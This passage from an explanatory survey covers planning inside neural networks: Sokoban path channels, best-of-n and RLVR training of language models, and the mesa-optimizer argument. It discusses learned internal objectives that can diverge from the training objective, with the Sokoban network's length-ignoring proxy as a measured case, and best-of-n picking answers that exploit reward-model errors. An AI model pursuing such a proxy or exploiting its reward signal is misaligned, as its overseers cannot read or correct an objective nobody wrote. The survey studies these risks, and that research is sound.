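The edits specify only the start of the long route, and the maps show the network filling in the rest. This is good evidence that the plan guides the moves. However, the 200 levels of each kind are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, and the results for the control edits varied widely.

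*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on standard levels. Editing the box directions produced the intended push 49.3% of the time, and many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped a box. The rate was 82.5% when any of the three alternative directions counted as a success. If the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually returned to a better one.

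AI research agents have repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they received a trained DRC and the research question, but not Bush and colleagues' results. They recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings on average. They missed the finding that plans grow from both ends, which an analysis of the network's weights supports.

### How the network builds and abandons a path

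That analysis comes from Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so it can be read without probes. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold paths for boxes, the player or both. Erasing the state these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

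Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is finished.

The plan develops through *kernels*, the small grids of weights that carry numbers from one square and channel to another:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate a few path squares next to them.
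2. Extension kernels copy the activation to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other kernels start a turn, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight for as long as they can.
3. Walls and targets add negative numbers, which stop the path.
4. At a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along the path and erase it.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

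In one level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back toward the junction and weakened the first choice, and a path in the other direction grew until it joined the path from the box. When the team forced the values at the last wall to be positive, the plan continued through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit kept a failing path from disappearing in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure is lower, as expected, because short-term paths also disappear when a competing direction suppresses them.

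The extension kernels are a partial model of the game, since they encode where a push takes a box, although nobody trained the network to predict this. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is probably not an accident of one training run.

### Plans that fade on large boards

The network was trained on boards 10 squares wide, including the outer walls. To run it on larger boards, the researchers replaced its final layers, which accept only one board size, with a small probe that reads off the next move. The network then solved the level with the two dead ends at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40. On the 40×40 board, the activation faded as the path grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

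A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each extension multiplies the activation by 0.8. After 15 squares, 3.5% is left. If all the weights that carry the activation were 1.2 times as large, the factor would be 0.96 and 54% would be left after 15 squares. If they were 1.4 times as large, the factor would be 1.12 and the activation would grow with every square.

The real network behaves roughly this way. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve the 40×40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic. A hand-written search would need more time on a larger board, but its routes wouldn't fade with distance. The learned procedure works on new layouts, but only over distances similar to those the network saw in training.

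### Are alternatives compared, and by what score?

The DRC's planning would count as internal search only if it compared candidate plans by score. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. The paper looked for a stored value for each plan and didn't find one. The number of steps the network needed to solve a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

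The 2025 paper found that the network's weights implement a comparison between routes. In a level with two equally good routes, both appear in the path channels at the first tick, and within a few ticks the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. Removing the kernels through which the two directions suppress each other left both routes active. This is causal evidence that the routes compete inside the network, which was missing for Leela, where rival moves might compete only at the output.

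The score is the strength of the route's own activation, not an estimate of reward. The team showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network finished both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short, the network kept the shorter one. In normal play, the network usually keeps shorter routes because they connect first.

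Choosing whichever route connects first can still count as search. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, also finds the shortest route by extending all routes at the same rate and stopping when one reaches the goal. But in the DRC, the number that represents a route also serves as its score, so an experimenter can't run the cleanest test, which would be to change the score while leaving the route alone.

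Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, with the path activations as its learned objective. The evidence for internal search is stronger here than for any of the distilled networks in earlier sections, but it covers only the choice between routes for a single box. Nobody has shown that the network compares complete solutions. Much of Sokoban's difficulty is deciding which box to move first, and the researchers can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes. They also found that moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

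### Steps at run time

The DRC shows that a network can learn to plan without imitating a planner. A network doesn't need recurrence to form a plan either. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without recurrence in the same way, and a probe could read future box moves from it about as accurately as from the DRC. That network forms its plan within a single pass, much as Leela's policy network looks ahead in its middle layers. It carries nothing over from one move to the next, so standing still doesn't help it.

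The DRC can keep working on the same plan, and it has learned to take extra steps that give it time to do so. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step in this version of the game reduces the reward by 0.1 and finishing earns 10, so, ignoring discounting, an extra step breaks even if it raises the chance of finishing by one percentage point. The plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

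Other versions of the network could also stand still, for a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller this penalty was, the more the player stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps used for the two stayed roughly constant. A fixed-depth policy cannot use such steps for further computation.

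## Search trained into language models

The Sokoban network could gain time to plan by walking in circles. A language model gains time by writing out its reasoning before it answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can also run a search around the model, by having it write many answers to the same question and keeping the best. If they then train the model on the answers they kept, they are doing expert iteration:

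1. The current model writes several answers to each question in a large set.
2. A program checks the answers, or a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them.
3. The program keeps the answers that pass, or the one with the highest score.
4. Supervised learning raises the probability of the kept answers.
5. The improved model writes the next batch.

This planner is random shooting with whole answers as the candidates. It needs no world model because the checker evaluates the finished answer directly.

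### Best-of-n in a single sample

Keeping the highest-scoring of n answers is called best-of-n sampling, and its effect depends only on how the answers rank. For a given answer, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower. If the model answers once, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the original probability of each answer by

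n × u^(n−1).

With n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely. A median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns. That is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, which works out to −1/n. So

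KL(best-of-n‖original) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, and for n = 256 it is 4.55 nats, so 16 times as much computation multiplies the divergence by only about 2.5. If some answers have the same score, the formula is an upper bound. For example, suppose a checker only marks answers right or wrong and the model is right 10% of the time. Best-of-16 is then right 81% of the time, and its divergence is 1.42 nats.

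Best-of-16 sampling produces a probability distribution over answers, and a network that learned this distribution could match best-of-16 with one sample at run time. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues train a network to do this in *BOND* (2024). The task is hard because the network must favor good answers before they are scored, so it has to learn from many questions what the scorer tends to prefer.

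One method for distilling best-of-n sampling into a network mixes the two orders of the KL divergence. Supervised learning on the answers that best-of-n picks minimizes KL(best-of-n‖network). Reinforcement learning on the network's own answers minimizes KL(network‖best-of-n). The main part of its reward is ln u, where u is the fraction of the original model's answers that rank no higher than the given answer. The method estimates u by comparing each answer with a few from the original model. In a summarization test with n = 8, an equal mix kept both divergences low and produced higher-ranking answers than supervised learning alone.

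With ln u as the reward, the best-of-n distribution maximizes the average reward minus 1/(n − 1) times the KL divergence from the original model. This tradeoff has the same form as those for MPPI and tree search. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature, which brings the method even closer to MPPI.

Several rounds of distillation with a small n can replace one round with a large n. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already matches best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so four perfect rounds reach best-of-16. Each round moves the model 0.19 nats from the previous one, but the four together move it 1.84 nats from the original. In the summarization test, the reward kept rising with repeated rounds but leveled off in runs with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16. Google used a version that compares two samples at a time to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

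Choosing from more samples isn't always better, because the reward model makes mistakes and best-of-n increasingly picks answers that exploit them as n grows. Distillation then stores those choices in the weights, and may also remove variety that a later search could use. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the alternative of keeping best-of-n at run time and training the model to supply the candidates. Such a model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, especially when n is large.

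### One try against many

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming, developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In a common version, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. Training then raises the probability of solutions that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. Unlike the loop above, this method also learns from failed solutions.

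Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or mainly lets it solve in one try what it could already solve in many. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right, before and after training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

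| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A program that tried 256 answers and recognized a correct one would be a planner, so the difference in success rate between one try and 256 is a planner-policy gap. On the test problems, this gap shrinks from 58.9 points to 35.6. About a fifth of the reduction comes from the planner getting worse, which also happened in guided policy search.

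With many tries, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A trained version solved 19, all of which the original model also solved. Some right answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from a grade-school set. Programming tasks, where guesses seldom pass the tests, showed the same trend.

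However, the loss was still under one point after 150 steps, and three of the six algorithms they compared did slightly better than the original model on the test problems with 256 tries.

A model's chance of solving a problem within many tries can fall while its average accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. In 256 tries it is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%, the average for one try rises from 15.5% to about 45%, but the chance of solving B in 256 tries falls to 23%. Training does little to prevent this because, at a 1% success rate, only 8% of groups of eight attempts at B contain a correct solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that problems the model never solves provide no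 reward to learn from.

### Longer training and newer evidence

One reply is that the training was too short. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead even with many tries. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also describes the view that the loss appears only in specialized domains where the original model was already well trained.

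Two later results suggest that longer training helps, but mostly by making a model more likely to succeed on its first try. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model for thousands of steps. Success within 1,024 tries rose early and then leveled off, while success in one try kept climbing. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But in a separate test of 29 problems that a model solved only after training, the original model could solve all of them within 64 tries.

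Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems to see whether training had brought some gains despite an overall decline. On three test sets, with 256 tries per problem, the original model solved 711 problems and failed 265. After training, it solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Many of these changes could be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in several hundred tries may succeed in one test and fail in the next. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more right answers, which is more than chance would likely produce. By the same standard, at least 32 of the losses after training were real.

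Chen and colleagues trace the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, success in one try rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two of the test sets, while success in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their remedy concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. On a set of olympiad problems, it raised success in one try from 28.5% to 37.1% and left success in 256 tries unchanged at 78.5%, whereas a standard algorithm reduced success in 256 tries to 68.7%. They trained each method only once, but the result suggests that the losses aren't inevitable.

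The latest results don't settle whether training extends what a model can solve. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training improved a one-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school problems from 58.0% to 61.3% with one try per problem, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They still conclude that training mainly helps the model choose among solutions it already had, partly because its internal ability to detect reasoning errors barely changed. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting results to forgetting. Training on hard problems can extend what a model solves, but the model also forgets easier problems, which hides the gain except on unfamiliar tasks where it forgets little.

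Most of the evidence suggests that this training mainly helps a model solve in one try problems it could already solve in many. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which starting an answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain without any training. But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, and most of these experiments used small models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra samples help most on problems a model rarely solves, so when training removes the ability to solve them, later search becomes less useful.

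The limit seems to come from what the model samples, since a stronger teacher can get past it. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely in each round, and a one-in-a-million answer would appear in only about one of every 62,500 groups of 16. A teacher can supply that answer directly. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its original version at every number of tries. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 104 billion parameters on solutions from their trillion-parameter model. The smaller model scored 78.0% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 65.3% after its own reinforcement learning.

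### Search in the written reasoning

A chess policy network chooses a move in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A language model also has a fixed number of layers, but it runs through them again for every token and can read what it has already written. It can therefore write down a candidate solution, test it, reject it and try another, without an external program to compare the candidates. Training can change how the model searches, but the search still takes place at run time.

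One of the original model's solutions in Yue and colleagues' paper shows how this can work. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. The model's first equation gives a negative number, which the model rejects as impossible. Its second attempt ends in 900 = 1,924, which it also rejects. Its third gives the correct answer, 73.

But the third attempt contains two errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. It did generate candidates and test them, but its test caught only implausible results.

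### Training on a written account of a search

Developers can also generate the reasoning text from a real search. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues trained MuZero-style programs on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Each program ran a tree search of 50 simulations per move, and the team turned the results into about 15,600 training examples for language models.

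Four fifths of the examples are questions about which move to make, and the rest are about the board, such as which moves are legal. For each move question, a program replays the search's choice under the real rules and describes what happens. It may add the most-visited alternative and one reply by the opponent, but it compares the two moves only if the chosen move's estimated value is at least 0.05 higher or it leads to a better final result. The visit counts and values help determine what the text includes but never appear in it. In Hex and Go, by contrast, the visit counts were the training target.

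Molfetta and colleagues trained models on these accounts in two ways. In plain imitation, the model learns to reproduce the text. In *self-distillation*, the model writes its own answer, and a frozen copy that is given the account computes probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. The model learns to match those probabilities without access to the account. The frozen copy is a privileged teacher, much like the planner in the quadrotor experiment, and it labels text that the model itself writes.

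As a control, they repeated the self-distillation with moves from a player that followed hand-written rules and did no search. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on six mathematics tests and on board games it had not been trained on.

| Training | Mathematics average | Games won | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 15% | 65.0% |
| Imitation of the search accounts | 30.3% | 20% | 34.9% |
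| Self-distillation, rule-based player | 33.9% | 35% | 70.1% |
| Self-distillation, search accounts | 36.6% | 45% | 75.1% |

The version without search produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points gained in games. Search therefore accounts for at most 2.7 points in mathematics and 10 in games. This model's win rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each came from about 20 games, so the 10 points may be only two more wins. In a separate comparison, changing how the teacher was updated raised the mathematics average by 4.7 points, more than search did.

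Results for larger models were also mixed. When allowed to reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B won 62.7% of games after self-distillation from search and 55.8% after the control, but its mathematics scores hardly changed. Plain imitation reduced its win rate from 53.7% to 16.4%, largely because most of its moves became illegal, so an accurate account of a search evidently isn't enough to teach a model to search.

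Molfetta and colleagues ran the trained models without a search program and report no scores with one added, so the experiment doesn't measure a planner-policy gap. They found that the trained model tended to win when its moves agreed with those of a new search, but a model with good learned responses would show the same pattern.

### Shortening the reasoning

Distillation can also shorten the reasoning a model writes. Partway through training their trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the shortest correct one. They then had the model remove any passages it classified as redundant, and trained the original model on the shortened solutions. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. Selecting only correct solutions may explain some of that gain.

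Further reinforcement learning trained the model to work within three length limits. The table shows its accuracy on the AIME, a Harvard–MIT tournament and a set of olympiad-style problems.

| Average tokens written | AIME 2026 | Harvard–MIT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

Cutting the text from about 20,800 tokens to 8,100 lowers the score by less than one point on the AIME and about four on the tournament. Cutting it to 2,400 lowers both scores by more than 20 points. Training can evidently remove much of the text, but on these problems the model still depends on thousands of tokens of computation at run time.

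The length of a model's output is a poor measure of how much it searches. During the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues found that solutions kept getting longer even on easy problems that the model already solved on its first try. In a smaller model, doubling the length limit nearly doubled the average solution length but barely increased the reward.

On some tasks the written reasoning may be unnecessary. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested how much a model's written reasoning affects its final answer. Where the effect was small and the reasoning was hard to verify, training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning.

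## Does a distilled policy contain search?

When a language model writes down several solutions and rejects some of them, readers can see the search in its text. A network that answers in one pass would have to search in its activations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a trained network that searches this way a mesa-optimizer, and argues that training could produce one without anyone intending it.

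Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Planners fit this definition, and so does a training algorithm such as gradient descent, which searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. In their terms, the training algorithm is the *base optimizer* and its loss or reward is the *base objective*. If the trained network also searches, the objective inside it is the *mesa-objective*.

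Under this definition, whether a system searches depends on what it computes, not on how well it performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because a person did that searching while designing it. A distilled policy might likewise perform well without searching, because the planner searched earlier.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Alignment researchers describe a similar contrast with two terms from Bayesian statistics. *Direct* optimization, which a planner does, searches for the action a with the lowest cost L(a, x) in the present situation x. *Amortized* optimization, such as distillation, learns a map from situations to actions by searching for network weights that reproduce good actions across many example situations. Each new situation then takes only one run of the network.

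With enough samples and an accurate model, a planner can find the best action even if it is unlike any it has chosen before. A policy that trains for longer on fixed data, by contrast, only gets closer to the best fit to that data, and its choices in unfamiliar situations depend on how the network generalizes. Some researchers therefore expect amortized systems to be more predictable and probably safer.

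Others object that extra computation can also be used to produce new data, as in expert iteration, where the policies keep moving toward what a long search would choose. Fitting a dataset also doesn't make a policy safe if the dataset contains harmful choices. But the main difficulty is that "amortized" describes how the network was trained, not what it computes. The network might fit a planner's choices best by running a small planner internally.

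### The argument that distillation produces a mesa-optimizer

The argument has four premises:

1. A planner's choices are too varied to store.
2. A compact way to reproduce them is to search.
3. Training finds that compact way.
4. The search inside the network has an objective of its own, which may differ from the planner's cost.

Hubinger and colleagues argue for versions of all four as hypotheses about training in general. *Institutional AI* (2026) claims more strongly that these pressures make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems, because encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters. Distillation looks like an especially good candidate for mesa-optimization, since a search produced the labels.

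### How much a policy has to store

In small control problems, a planner's choices are easy to store. The explicit MPC laws described earlier have between 3 and 2,317 regions, so training a network to copy them puts little pressure on it to do anything more elaborate. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as another case where simple rules are enough.

In chess, by contrast, the smallest transformer in Ruoss and colleagues' main comparison can't have stored its training labels one by one, because the ChessBench dataset has about 1,700 labels for every parameter in that network. It had to learn regularities that many positions share, but those needn't include a search procedure.

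Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show how variety could favor search. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits every time the network runs, and spreads the rest evenly over the N kinds of situation. Each situation then gets

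(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

One more bit of search at run time is worthwhile as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x²:

| Kinds of situation | Bits each, without search | Bits each, with the best amount of search | Bits from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search hardly matters with ten kinds of situation, but with a thousand it does all the work.

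A planner's labels may weaken this incentive. A label identifies a good action in one state, whereas the result of a game only vaguely indicates which moves were good. Distillation therefore probably supplies more bits than trial and error for the same amount of training. If P were ten times as large, search would still add 25 bits in the middle row, raising it from 1,000 to 1,025, but those bits would matter much less.

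The model also assumes that nothing learned in one kind of situation helps in another, although in chess much of it does. The transformers solved thousands of puzzles they had never seen, so the number of separate kinds of situation must be far smaller than the number of positions.

### Compact policies that don't search

A compact policy may not have to search, but Hubinger and colleagues use a long maze to illustrate why compactness could favor search. A route with 100,000 two-way junctions takes 12.5 kilobytes to write down turn by turn, while a program that solves any maze can take less than one kilobyte. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore favor a general maze solver even if training used only one maze.

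But the maze solver is short to describe and slow to run. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on description length favors mesa-optimizers, while a penalty on computation time favors heuristics worked out during training. Distillation usually aims to make decisions faster at run time, so it tends to penalize computation time.

The short description also depends on a loop. A program can repeat the same few lines thousands of times, but a network without recurrence runs each layer once, so every further step of search needs its own weights. A chess transformer applies the same weights to all 64 squares, so it could examine many moves in parallel with relatively few weights, but following one of them many steps ahead would still take many layers.

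Some complicated policies have compact descriptions that involve no search. For example, a deep enough network could compute the best policy in Dong and colleagues' binary-digit problem without comparing actions. The exponential resource requirement that *Institutional AI* mentions is a reason to compute something at run time, but not specifically to search.

In chess, an external tree search greatly strengthens a network without adding any weights, though it takes more computation time. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could plausibly play chess well only if it learned something like a tree search. Several networks have since become strong players without external search, though they learned from labels produced by planners. Leela's policy network, the best studied of them, looks ahead along a few lines, but nobody has shown that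 it scores the positions where those lines end. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly, so policies for other tasks may contain less of it.

### What training finds

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and each step usually has to improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search procedure might be hard to reach this way, because much of it may have to be in place before it helps. A network that represents several candidate moves but can't yet compare them may play no better than one that represents a single move.

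In the Sokoban network, this obstacle turned out to be small. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the weights through which rival directions suppress each other, using copies of the network saved during training. These weights were close to zero for the first 10 million steps. The full pattern had appeared by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the 2-billion-step training run. Later training only strengthened the weights.

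However, that network had the advantages of reusing its weights at every tick, carrying its plan over between moves, and storing numbers in a grid that matches the board. Hubinger and colleagues had listed memory and shared weights among the features that would make mesa-optimizers more likely. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

A network's fixed number of layers limits how many search steps can follow one another, which is a common reason for doubting that it can contain a powerful search. It limits the number of candidates less strictly. A network could in principle look one move ahead by evaluating 30 moves in parallel, using no more layers than it needs for one. Taufeeque and colleagues also cite a 2023 argument by von Oswald and colleagues that transformers perform linear regression on examples in their input. That would be a simple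 kind of optimization at fixed depth, although it involves no plans or actions. Fixed depth therefore makes a long internal search unlikely but doesn't rule out a shallow one. It limits a language model even less, because the model can continue a search from one token to the next.

Training can also produce heuristics even when a short, exact algorithm exists. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues that found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. Network size may have opposing effects here. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, but it also has more room for heuristics and so less need to compress them.

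### The objective of an internal search

A distilled policy that searches involves three objectives: the planner's cost function, the training loss, and the objective of the network's internal search, called a mesa-objective. The training loss measures how closely the network matches the planner's choices, so training would never compare the mesa-objective directly with either of the others. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a mesa-objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. Similarly, an image classifier can learn that white animals are dogs if that is true of its training pictures.

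The one-dimensional control problem from the section on explicit MPC shows how little the labels may reveal. The planner minimizes u² + (x + u)², but a network that minimized (u + x/2)² would choose the same action in every state. Even the planner's scores for all the actions it rejected wouldn't separate the two, because

u² + (x + u)² = 2(u + x/2)² + x²/2,

and the last term doesn't depend on the action. Now suppose somebody installs a motor twice as strong, so that the next state is x + 2u, and both systems learn of the change. The planner switches to u = −0.4x (within the limits), while the network's objective still favors u = −0.5x. No amount of data from the old motor could have prevented this.

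Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-objective to be a proxy, an objective that correlates with the training objective but is easier to pursue. Their example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a desire for food and a dislike of pain. A proxy saves computation at run time because training has already selected a goal that tends to lead to success.

The Sokoban network seems to use a proxy of this kind. Every step reduces the reward, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the activations that represent a route don't take its length into account. They induced the network to keep a longer route, whose extra steps would have reduced the reward by at least 0.6 points. They describe the mismatch as benign. They needed an artificial intervention to reveal it, and the network learned from rewards instead of a planner's labels, but the result is a measured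 case of a network whose internal criterion for choosing actions differs from its training objective.

A mesa-objective also matters only as far as it controls what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that later layers in Leela can override a correct look-ahead result. A network could therefore contain a search with its own objective and still not act on that objective consistently.

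### Training with a search program attached

If a hand-written program outside the network does the search, the network might not need to learn to search itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the network supply only the objective and leaving the search to such a program. The network gains less from learning to search as the program does more.

Whether an external search removes the policy's need to search internally probably depends on what training rewards. In Step-MPPI, training adjusts the network according to how well the whole controller performs, including its sampling step, so the network gains little by learning to do what the sampling already does. AlphaZero, Leela and BMPC instead train the policy to match the search's choices, which become harder to match with heuristics alone as the search gets deeper.

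Leela fits this reasoning, since its network learned to look ahead even though a tree search chose every move in its training games. But comparing Leela with the Sokoban network can't isolate the effect of external search, because the two differ in task, architecture and training method. A better experiment would be to train the same network on the same task with and without external search, and compare what each version computes.

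Removing the search after training doesn't change the policy's weights, so the policy can't gain an internal search and can only use what it has already learned. On the Control Suite, TD-MPC2's policy fell far short of its planner, while BMPC's policy, which learned from its planner's choices, nearly matched that planner.

The planner's cost function disappears along with the search. Engineers can read and change that function, but they can't do the same with an objective in the raw policy. If the policy has a mesa-objective, nobody wrote it, and finding it would require work like that done on the Sokoban network.

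The incentive to search internally may return if training continues after the external search is removed, because reward then depends on how well the network plays by itself. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network this way, it mostly promoted moves it had already ranked highly. This looks more like a change in preferences than a new search procedure, but the training may have been too short for a search procedure to develop.

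### Pursuing a goal without searching

A policy can steer reliably toward a goal without comparing any actions, as a thermostat does with a single rule. *Selection vs Control* objects that the definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues covers only systems that select among options, which leaves out control systems like the thermostat.

Abram Demski therefore distinguishes two terms in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A *mesa-searcher* uses an internal search to reach its objective. A *mesa-controller* is any learned policy that steers effectively toward an objective, whether or not it searches. The quadrotor network from the section on guided policy search is probably a mesa-controller that doesn't search.

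Demski also argues that there is no clear line between searching and remembering. He describes a range of strategies, and the systems in earlier sections cover most of it:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Trying a large number of options | Random shooting |
| Search guided by heuristics | AlphaZero's tree search |
| Repeated steps that exploit the structure of the problem | The quadrotor's trajectory optimizer |
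| Direct calculation | Setting the derivative of the cost to zero |
| A few tests that lead to a stored answer | Explicit MPC |
| A plain table of answers | A list of positions and moves |

A distilled policy could fall anywhere in this range, or use different strategies in different situations.

Demski argues that the difference may not matter for safety, because a mesa-controller that pursues the wrong goal as effectively as a mesa-searcher does just as much harm. Richard Ngo replied that the term then covers every highly competent policy, and that "competent policy" would be a clearer name. Demski agreed that the definition was too broad. He proposed excluding completely *myopic* policies, such as one that answers each question without steering events any further, but he didn't settle on an exact definition of myopic.

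He also considers whether the important property is an explicitly represented goal. A policy without one can still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but there is little reason for all those mistakes to serve the same wrong goal. Search and explicit goals can occur separately. The formula −wx/(1 + w) from the section on explicit MPC takes the weight on reaching zero as an input, so it represents part of its goal, but it doesn't compare alternatives. The Sokoban network compares routes, but it scores them by the activations that represent them, not by a separately stored objective.

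### Tests for internal search

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs: a way to represent states, a model of which states can follow, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing between finished plans. Look-ahead does not need the last. Bush and colleagues define planning more loosely, as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them.

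Researchers can test for internal search by changing the goal without retraining, by giving the network more steps at run time, or by looking for the scores of candidates it rejected. The table gives results for three of the policies in earlier sections.

| Policy | New goal or task | More run-time steps | Scores of rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit MPC law | Kept its old actions | No steps to add | None stored |
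| Leela's policy network | Changed its choices after researchers weakened a preference | Impossible within one pass | Two lines found, but no scores |
| Sokoban network | Replanned in 8 of 10 altered levels | Solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels | Found for rival routes of one box |

A new goal is a fair test only if the network can receive information about it. In the chess variant Horde, the network had no way to receive the new win condition. None of the Sokoban experiments described earlier tested a new reward. In those levels, researchers added or removed walls during play, which changed the route but not the goal.

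Experimenters could instead edit the goal inside the network, if they could find it. The steering experiment in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* comes closest. Making Leela's network give less weight to the opponent's threats changed its choices in many puzzles. This doesn't show that the network searches, because a mesa-controller with a learned preference for safe moves would respond the same way.

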